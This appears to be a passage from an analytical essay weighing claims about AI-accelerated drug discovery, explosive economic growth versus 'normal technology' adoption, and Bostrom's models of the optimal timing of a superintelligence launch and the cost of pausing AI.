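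*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a results for rentosertib. The trial randomly assigned patients to one of three doses (18 patients each) or a placebo (17), and neither they nor their doctors knew which. It mainly tested safety. In the rentosertib groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhea.

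The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in those on the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from these intervals gives it a range from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The result is encouraging but could still be luck, particularly since the trial tested three doses.

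The same intervals imply a standard deviation of about 190 ml. By the formula above, a trial would therefore need about 40 patients per group to detect a difference of 119 ml reliably, or about 160 per group if the true effect is half as large.

Other AI companies have had less success. In a phase 2a trial in 2023, an eczema drug from the British company BenevolentAI reduced itching and inflammation no more than a placebo. Hassabis had said that Isomorphic would have drugs in trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

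A few trials can't establish whether AI has raised the success rate. If the true rate were 30%, about six of the next 20 AI-designed drugs to enter trials would win approval instead of two, and nobody would know the full result until well into the 2030s.

The evidence for faster discovery is much better. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, two Claude models designed proteins that attach to 14 of the 15 targets they tried, a task that has taken specialists weeks or months per target. But a protein that attaches to its target may still fail as a drug, because it also has to reach the right tissue without harming the patient, and the target has to matter in the disease.

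### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists in many fields describe a similar imbalance. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

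Hall (2026) notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the sample came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A growing backlog of hypotheses is also ambiguous. If most of the new hypotheses are poor, a better AI could shrink the backlog by discarding them, but if many are good, science needs more laboratories. James Zou, a Stanford researcher whom Hall interviewed, says that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

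Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions to estimate what automation could achieve. If AI did everything except the physical work, output on the same budget would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing, but only three- to fourfold in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital (2026). Researchers in those two fields spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which would limit their speed-up to at most 2.5-fold under the bottleneck formula, so Anthropic's economic model must also allow them to rearrange their work. With present AI, the model gives a 1.41-fold gain in chemistry. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and the calculations leave out much of the cost of equipment and materials.

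### Steps that need patients, time or permission

Researchers can learn some facts about a drug only by giving it to people. They have to treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. An AI could remove the need to treat that many patients only by predicting the side effect, and regulators would need good evidence that its predictions are reliable.

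Hassabis is realistic about how to get that evidence. Hvylya reports that he expects the real change to come after perhaps a dozen AI-designed drugs have gone through the whole process. Regulators could then compare the models' predictions with the actual results, and might drop some steps, such as animal tests. But a dozen drugs is a small sample, and a model that predicted all 12 results correctly could still have a true accuracy below 80%.

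Aging is the hardest case because the result takes decades to appear. Amodei supports his forecast of a 150-year lifespan by noting that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. He acknowledges that much of that gain came from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, while the next doubling would require slowing aging. He also notes that people might achieve this but not know it within the decade. He thinks a reliable biological measure of aging may be the most important need, because it would let researchers judge a treatment without waiting for people to die.

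Candidates for such a measure already exist. In *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026), Insilico reports that rentosertib had promising effects on six "aging clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins. This doesn't show that anyone will live longer, since a drug can change the proteins without slowing the decline that normally accompanies them. Insilico also used aging clocks to choose the drug's target, so good results on them are less surprising than they would be for a drug whose target was chosen without them.

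A cure also has to reach the people who need it. Doctors have been able to cure most cases of tuberculosis for decades, but it still kills more than a million people a year. Amodei acknowledges that eradicating infectious diseases everywhere also depends on overcoming poverty.

### Whether a stronger AI would need fewer experiments

All these estimates largely assume that science will be done as it is now, but a strongly superhuman AI might learn far more from each experiment, or from existing results. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where laboratory work limits the speed of research, AI can design a better next experiment by comparing hypotheses with earlier results on a scale no person could match.

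Suppose, for example, that exactly one of 1,000 possible explanations for a disease is correct. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough. If the AI can plan all ten in advance, laboratories can run them simultaneously and finish in the time it takes to run one. With yes-or-no experiments, no amount of intelligence can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten, unless existing data already rule out enough of the explanations. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, and their results are noisy, so the gain in biology would be smaller.

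Sometimes a calculation can replace an experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which researchers used to have to measure in the laboratory. But it learned from a huge collection of shapes they had already measured. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs have tended to come in fields with good existing data. Nobody has a comparable collection of data on how human bodies respond to new kinds of drugs over many years. A strongly superhuman AI might work out those responses from chemistry and cell biology, or it might be stuck like the particle physicists, with many good theories and too few measurements to test them.

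Researchers could already start testing the claim that stronger AI can make many clinical trials unnecessary. A company could publish its model's predictions for phase 2 and phase 3 trials before the results are known, particularly for drugs with new targets. Predictions about old trials are weaker evidence because the results may be in the model's training data. If the predictions became much more accurate with each new model, that would support the claim. If they improved for a while and then stalled until new patient data arrived, the likely bottleneck would be a lack of data.

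Researchers could also count how many experiments each confirmed discovery requires. In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human attempts did. But those were AI research experiments, which require only computing hardware and time.

### How much each level could change

The promised benefits require different levels of AI, and most of them also require something that AI can't produce by thinking.

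| Benefit | Lowest level at which it is plausible | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| More candidate drugs | Models of late 2026 | Laboratories to test them |
| Better choice of targets | Economically transformative AI | New data on human biology |
| Far fewer failed trials | Human-level AI, in large numbers | Patients, and years of results to confirm it |
| Simulation that replaces most trials | Strongly superhuman AI | Enough data, and regulators who trust it |
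| Reversal of aging | Unknown, possibly strongly superhuman AI | Decades of follow-up or a proven measure of aging |

Economically transformative AI could give companies more and somewhat better drugs to test, but it wouldn't cure nearly all diseases. The 1.6-fold limit on speeding up drug development applies at this level because people and laboratories still carry out the trials.

Large numbers of human-level AIs could search for targets that nobody has had time to study and analyze every failed trial in detail. If they raised the success rate to 30%, the world would gain new treatments three times as fast, provided it could run the extra trials. The benefit would be enormous, but it would arrive over decades.

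Amodei's forecast assumes millions of moderately superhuman AIs. AIs at this level could plausibly speed up biological discovery greatly and lead to cures for some diseases within ten years, especially diseases in which a good drug shows its effect within weeks. Curing nearly all diseases in that time would require most drugs to complete trials in about the one year he describes, including drugs for diseases that progress slowly, and he doesn't show how that would work.

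With strongly superhuman AI, the claim becomes plausible, though still uncertain, because such a system might predict a drug's effects accurately enough to make most trials unnecessary. People would then have to choose between starting a lifelong drug based on an AI's prediction that it is safe and waiting years for a trial to confirm it.

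## Explosive growth or ordinary technology

Steps that AI can't speed up limit growth in the whole economy as well as progress in medicine. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. Some researchers think AI could raise that to 30%, which would double output in under three years. Others expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and to take decades to change how people work. The two sides disagree about history and institutions, and they often assume different levels of AI capability.

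### How output could buy more workers

A growing company can buy more machines but has to compete for a limited number of workers. The tenth machine per worker adds less output than the first, so investment alone can't keep growth fast. If AI could do all the work, companies could add labor by buying more AI, and the limited number of workers would no longer hold back growth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine worker and its equipment cost $50,000 to buy and produce $75,000 of goods a year. If the owners spend 20% of that output on expansion, each machine pays for 0.3 of a new one every year. The number of machines and their total output then both grow by 30% a year.

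Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review the case for and against such a loop. They define *explosive growth* as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak, so a recovery from a crash doesn't count. They are open about the AI they assume, which can flexibly replace human labor across a wide range of tasks. If nothing wears out, growth in their simpler model comes to roughly

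growth = 30% × (s / 0.2) × (15,000 / c)^0.7

where *s* is the share of output that people invest and *c* is the cost in dollars of an AI that does one person's work. The $15,000 comes from 2023 chip prices and an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. A higher estimate, 10¹⁶, makes each AI worker ten times as expensive and cuts growth to 6%. Robots matter just as much. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot costs about $100,000 but leave robots out of the calculation, and adding one per worker would cut growth to about 7%. (The $15,000 also pays for only one year of computing, while the model needs the price of hardware that lasts. That was about 2.5 times as much in 2023, though chips have probably become cheap enough since then to cancel the error.) The argument therefore requires AI workers to be cheap as well as capable.

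More workers also means more researchers. If their ideas keep improving the machines, growth speeds up every year instead of staying at 30%. Ideas are getting harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate if 10% more capital, which now includes the AI workers, raises output by more than 6.8%.

They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, partly because England's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed to stop the technology from spreading.

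*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, simulates a feedback loop with settings that anyone can adjust. Investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks and raises output, and part of the extra output buys more computing power. The model includes bottlenecks and the cost of expanding quickly, but it assumes that a single planner makes every investment decision for the good of all consumers. It also doesn't distinguish manual tasks from mental ones, so enough computing power automates plumbing in the same way as accounting. Epoch AI lists this among the model's limitations, but someone who uses only the simulator could easily miss that full automation also requires robots.

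### What happens if one task stays human

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in the late 2010s that growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, if the remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links".

Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks and 1,000 people, 100 on each task. AI takes over nine of the tasks and does them in unlimited quantity at practically no cost. Those nine tasks no longer hold anything up, and the 900 people who used to do them can move to the tenth. Output is then multiplied by

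- 10^(σ / (1 − σ)) if the 900 people stop working
- 10^(1 / (1 − σ)) if they all move to the tenth task

Here σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how well doing more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, doing more of one doesn't help at all.

| σ | Output if displaced people stop working | Output if they move to the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10 times |
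| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu's main example is the bottom right cell. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, and their simplest calculations don't move anyone to new tasks. Together, these assumptions give a multiple of 2.7. The two results differ by a factor of 37, although both assume the same AI and use essentially the same model.

Even a 100-fold gain happens only once. After that, extra machines add almost nothing because output is limited by the tenth task, which people still do, and output per person grows only as fast as people get better at it. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year. Growth could still be explosive while the gain is arriving, since a 100-fold rise over 17 years is about 31% a year. The same rise over 40 years is 12% a year, and a 2.7-fold rise over 40 years is only 2.5% a year.

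Automating the last tenth of the tasks matters more for long-run growth than automating the first nine tenths. Once AI can do the tenth task as well, production no longer has to wait for people, and the loop can run. With the machine workers from the first example, output is 14 times as large after ten years and 190 times as large after 20, and it keeps growing until land, energy or materials run short.

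Jones and Tonetti also find that if AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, in unlimited quantity, output would rise by only 18%. That is close to the effect of human-level AI without robots, but it assumes that the displaced office workers do nothing else. If they all took up physical work and doubled the labor there, output in the same model would rise by nearly 50%. Neither figure includes the effects of anything the AIs might invent.

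### How soon the weak links might disappear

Jones and Tonetti's model allows an explosion in the end, so their main disagreement with optimists is about timing. In one of their scenarios, automation continues at its historical pace and growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income only means that the model has stopped being realistic.)

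They admit that one of their measurements is "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT which tasks American industries had automated in each decade. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs, but the results are sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

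A past average is also a poor guide if AI can soon do most of the tasks that earlier machines couldn't. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical response to the paper, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, which is a disagreement about capability. But economists who expect slow growth don't necessarily expect AI to improve slowly. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

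Because of weak links, AI may also cause harm sooner than it brings benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that AI must automate the vast majority of these links to speed up growth, while breaking just one can do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system. A person can therefore expect little extra growth from an AI and still consistently consider it dangerous.

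### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish AI *methods*, such as a new language model, from *applications*, the products companies build with it, and *adoption*, in which people and organizations change how they work. Methods can improve within months, but adoption takes much longer.

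Electricity is their main example. As Narayanan recounts in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around assembly lines, which took about 40 years and required new training and labor laws.

He thinks software is at an early stage of the same process. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's job, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. By the bottleneck formula, even instant coding would make the whole job only about 1.5 times as fast.

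Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labor unnecessary. They divide "intelligence" into capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is how much it can change the world around it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A crane can lift far more than its operator, but the operator decides what it lifts. Similarly, the two expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

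"AI as Normal Technology" calls the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Like Grace, the paper argues that people owe their abilities mostly to accumulated knowledge and tools. It counts AI as one of those tools, so it holds that the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. It also says that some tasks have built-in limits, such as predicting the exact weather a year ahead.

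The point about tools is a good objection to vague definitions, including those that compare AI with one unaided person. The idea of strongly superhuman AI is still coherent, because it compares AI with humanity's combined efforts, including its use of tools. The weather example shows that neither people nor AI can solve some problems, but an AI could still outperform humanity at engineering or strategy without solving them.

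### Whether the argument assumes a limit on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow because of institutions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published five months after the essay, they write that AI's effects on society will be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. They give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite obvious drawbacks, a problem that a better language model wouldn't fix.

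Their case for continued human work and control does assume a limit on AI. It holds only if people with AI tools keep outperforming AI alone, because otherwise the person just adds cost and delay. AI alone already does better in chess, which they treat as an exception. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They may be right about those two tasks, but for their argument to work, the same must be true of most valuable work.

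Part of the case is a recommendation. Narayanan says a world in which AI owns and runs companies would already be dystopian, even if the AI had good values, and that governments should prevent it. That may be good advice, but competing companies and countries won't necessarily follow it.

In his 2026 talk, Narayanan claims that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI. According to the guide, the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens. But Narayanan also argues in the talk that self-improving AI wouldn't suddenly put everyone out of work, because obstacles such as clinical trials would remain. That makes it hard to know what would count as the discontinuity.

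If human-level AI arrived, laws, legal liability, construction and clinical trials would still cause delays, and much of the institutional argument would hold. The comparison with factories would be much weaker. Unlike electricity, a human-level AI could start work much as a new remote employee does, by reading the company's manuals and asking a colleague how to handle a late order. It could also help reorganize the company. Entrepreneurs could start companies designed around AI and take customers from those that were slow to change. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, makes the related criticism that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI isn't continuous with past technologies.

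Narayanan replies that "drop-in replacements" for workers are unrealistic because AI agents are unreliable. His team found that over about two years, leading models became dramatically more accurate, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. This helps explain slow adoption so far. But an AI too unreliable to hold an office job isn't human-level, so the finding can't show how quickly companies would adopt one that is.

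He also said in the talk that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. The AI proof in Yang–Mills theory is hard to reconcile with that claim, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

### Productivity and adoption so far

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. Both estimates predate the models of 2026.

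Official statistics can't yet show who was closer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is about the average since the 1940s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but at only 0.3% in manufacturing. Quarterly figures are volatile, so one good quarter is weak evidence of an AI boom.

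AI adoption is rising steadily. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. On that measure, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among companies with at least 250 employees, it has reached 40.7% (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). If overall use kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, 90% of businesses would be using AI in about eight years.

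Using AI a little is very different from reorganizing around it, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their companies, 69% used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their company over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or roughly 0.5% a year.

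The evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but it hardly counts against Erdil and Besiroglu's. Their feedback loop requires AI that can replace people at practically everything, and no such AI existed in 2026, so their model doesn't predict explosive growth yet.

### What would separate the two views

The most useful thing to measure is the delay between AI becoming able to do a job reliably and AI doing most of that job across an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that this delay will stay long, often decades, however good the models get. If it shrank to a year or two in several industries, including some with established companies and strict regulation, their main claim would be wrong. Measuring from the date of a high benchmark score would be unfair to them, because such a score doesn't show that a system is reliable.

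In a debate with Ajeya Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Narayanan said that a general-purpose assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his mind. By his own reliability measurements, no assistant had met that standard by July 2026.

Testing the explosive view requires an industry in which AI and robots do every step, such as one whose factories run without staff and help build new factories. Erdil and Besiroglu's model implies that the industry's output would grow about as fast as its owners could reinvest. If production kept stalling for lack of permits, minerals or customers, even with no human tasks left, reinvestment would drive growth less strongly than they think.

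National growth figures will be less decisive, at least for now. Annual growth of 4% in the United States would be consistent with either a good decade of ordinary technology or the early years of Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario. Sustained growth above 10% would be very hard to explain if AI were an ordinary technology like electricity. Continued growth of 2% would count against the explosive view only if AI could already do nearly all jobs, including physical ones, at a low price.

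### Growth at each level of capability

With economically transformative AI, people still do some necessary tasks, so the loop can't run on its own and Narayanan and Kapoor's account is the better guide. Growth could still be unusually fast for some years because automating all the other tasks would bring a one-time gain. But growth would approach 30% a year only if that gain were near the top of the range in the table and arrived within a decade or two, which Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption makes unlikely.

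Human-level AI without robots might directly raise output by between 18% (Jones and Tonetti's figure) and 50% (the gain if office workers moved to physical jobs). Companies would probably adopt it much faster than they adopted electricity, so assuming decades of delay would be hard to justify outside heavily regulated fields. Adding cheap robots that can do nearly all physical jobs would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's conditions and make growth of 30% a year plausible, though governments could still restrict it and energy or land could run short.

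Moderately superhuman AI could bring those robots sooner by improving their design and the factories that make them. People would still have to build the first ones, and that could take years. The claim that people will stay ahead by using AI as a tool also becomes doubtful at this level, because a person checking the AI's work would often slow it without improving it.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider strongly superhuman AI incoherent or impossible, so their framework offers little guidance if it arrives. Such an AI could probably remove the remaining human bottlenecks, leaving energy, materials and physical laws as the main limits on growth. But economic statistics mostly count what people consume and invest, so measured growth would also depend on whether whoever controlled the AI wanted to produce more for people.

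## The claim that pausing AI costs lives

A *pause* is a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying AI above some stated level of capability, and its supporters want to use the time to make AI safer. Opponents reply that about 170,000 people die every day, so if AI could cure diseases, each day of a pause would lead to deaths it might have prevented. The number of these deaths depends on what the delayed systems could have done for medicine, which people who quote the daily death toll seldom specify.

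Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the worry about AI takeover, has made the most detailed case against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he calculates when people alive today should want someone to launch a superintelligence, given that it might kill them all.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, a game nobody needs to play. Bostrom compares it instead to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. Waiting could bring a better surgeon, or the disease could kill the patient first. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because everyone alive is in a position similar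 to the patient's and will die without some radical advance in medicine.

Bostrom adopts a *person-affecting* standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, to see what follows from it. By this standard, human extinction is terrible because it kills about eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations adds nothing to the harm. He leaves for future work the *impersonal* standard, which would also count everyone who might be born later.

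### Launching now or never

The simplest model offers two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. A launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds and lengthens their lives. It raises average life expectancy if

risk of universal death < 1 − (years left without AI / years left with AI)

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any given year, and at that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Building superintelligence would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 97% risk, people would have a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, for an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40.

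Bostrom also considers a system that leaves aging alone and adds only 20 years. With 60 years instead of 40, the limit is 33%.

The formula also applies to weaker systems, although Bostrom doesn't use it for them. If AI produced somewhat better drugs and added two years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/42, or about 5%. The smaller expected benefit lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 5%, even though the formula and the standard of value stay the same.

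### Waiting for safer AI

The choice is usually when to launch rather than whether to. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year.

Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. After one year the risk is 18%, so the chance of a successful launch has risen from 80% to 82%. But a person has only a 97.5% chance of surviving the year, and 97.5% of 82% is about 80%, so waiting a year gains them almost nothing. With a starting risk of 50%, the same research would raise the chance of success from 50% to 55%, and waiting would be worthwhile.

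The general formula is

best delay = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk if the launch happens today, *m₀* is the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast research reduces the risk. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the best delay is zero for a starting risk of 5%, eight months for 20%, and 9.4 years for 50%.

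Very fast and very slow safety research both favor an early launch, because fast research soon makes AI safe and slow research leaves little to gain by waiting. Delays are longest between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and research reduces it steadily but slowly.

Most people also care more about next year than about a year several centuries away, which Bostrom models with a *discount rate*. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one now. 1,400 years then count as about 33, and 40 years count as about 18, so the limit in the now-or-never model drops from 97% to 44%. The best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

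The table applies Bostrom's formulas to three sizes of benefit. The last row, the discounted limits and the 11-year delay are extensions of his results.

| Years left with AI | Risk limit, now or never | Same limit with 3% discounting | Best delay at 20% risk, falling by a tenth a year (no discounting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 8 months |
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 11 years |
| 42 | 5% | 2% | 29 years |

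Even the eight-month figure is probably much too short, because the model's death rate is too high. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people, but the actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or less than 0.8%. The model assumes a constant yearly risk of death, whereas most people alive today, who have 40 years left on average, are unlikely to die soon and much more likely to die later. With the real death rate, adjusted for its rise as today's population ages, the formula gives a best delay of roughly ten years. If the starting risk is 5%, launching at once is still the best option under the formula.

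Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, and adds two refinements. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, people should launch sooner. But few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and this caution favors a longer wait. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year and 3% discounting, the better quality of life shortens the best delay from 11.3 years to 6.7, and caution raises it to 8.4.

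### A short pause once AGI exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. He expects it to slow down again after they have solved the easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available now. Research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year for five years after that. A starting risk of 20% falls to about 14% after 3.6 months and to 10.5% after 1.3 years. Another year would lower it only to about 10%, so in his model it is best to launch after 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. The exaggerated death rate makes these pauses somewhat too short as well.

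If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best policy in the model is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A pause of that length might be hard to arrange. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company alone relatively attractive, because it would end by itself once a competitor caught up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, so a pause of more than a year would require an agreement between companies or government action, and he thinks either would be more dangerous.

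He lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Or a temporary pause might become permanent. One critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that several of these describe a failed pause. That's true, but governments can only decide to attempt a pause, and they have to consider the chance that it will fail.

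### What "AGI" has to mean

Bostrom doesn't define AGI and superintelligence precisely, saying that his argument doesn't depend on exactly how they are distinguished. His models do work without a definition, because they contain no measure of capability, only a death rate before the launch and a lower one afterwards. The system can therefore be anything that brings about the lower rate.

But very few systems could keep eight billion people as healthy as 20-year-olds. Bostrom thinks near-AGI systems are unlikely to reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people are launching a system that would barely change the death rate or one that would nearly abolish death from disease. A company that announced "AGI" might have built a system that adds two years to the average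 life, and the 97% limit wouldn't apply to it.

Slow trials alone wouldn't change the now-or-never result much. If a superintelligence took ten years to cut the annual death rate to 1 in 1,400, and people died at the model's old rate until then, the limit would still be 96%. The size of the benefit matters far more. A system that can't defeat aging won't give people 1,400 years of life however long they wait, and defeating aging may well require strongly superhuman AI.

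Bostrom deserves credit for stating the benefit in numbers and for showing what happens when it is smaller. His main result assumes an implied threshold of capability that a careful reader can work out, but the threshold is hidden when someone repeats the 97% figure without mentioning the 1,400 years.

### Risk and benefit from the same system

A fair comparison uses the risk and the benefit of the same system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker AI has a 1% risk of killing everyone and would otherwise raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42. A much stronger one has a 30% risk and would otherwise raise it to 1,400. The table gives the average remaining life people could expect under each combination of risk and benefit.

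| | Benefit of the weaker AI | Benefit of the stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the weaker AI | 41.6 years | 1,386 years |
| Risk of the stronger AI | 29.4 years | 980 years |

Only the top left and bottom right cells describe systems that exist in the example. Someone who says that today's AI is fairly safe and that AI will soon cure aging is using the top right cell, which makes any delay look absurd. Any launch looks absurd to people who use the bottom left cell and say that nobody should risk extinction for slightly better medicines. By the person-affecting standard, launching either of the systems that exist is better than 40 years without AI, but the top left one is better by less than two years.

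The weaker system might help its developers build the stronger one. In that case, a decision about the weaker system should count both the risk and the benefit of the stronger one.

### If medicine improves first

The estimate of 40 more years of life without superintelligence could also change. If people expected to live much longer anyway, they would have less reason to hurry. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years. It might then make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. The drop wouldn't have to happen before people decided to wait, as long as they could foresee it.

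He tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. Superintelligence can then no longer lengthen lives, and the remaining reason to launch it is to improve them. The table gives the best pause in the scenario where AGI is available now.

| Starting risk | No breakthrough, 3% discount rate | Breakthrough, 3% | Breakthrough, 1.5% |
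|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |

At a 3% discount rate, a breakthrough that nearly abolishes death doesn't change the best pause for a 20% risk, mostly because people are impatient. In the model, they lose 2.5% for each year of waiting through the risk of death and 3% through discounting. The breakthrough removes nearly all of the first loss but none of the second. At a 1.5% discount rate, people lose less by waiting, so a much longer pause is worthwhile.

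A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance of a longevity breakthrough without superintelligence. This omission matters because that chance affects how much risk is worth taking to get superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, which he considers another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

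### Counting deaths per day

The popular version of the argument multiplies 170,000 deaths a day by the length of the pause, which gives 62 million for one year. The pause would cause that many deaths during the year only if the delayed system would have ended all death immediately. If the system would have prevented 1% of deaths, the figure is about 620,000, which is still a terrible loss.

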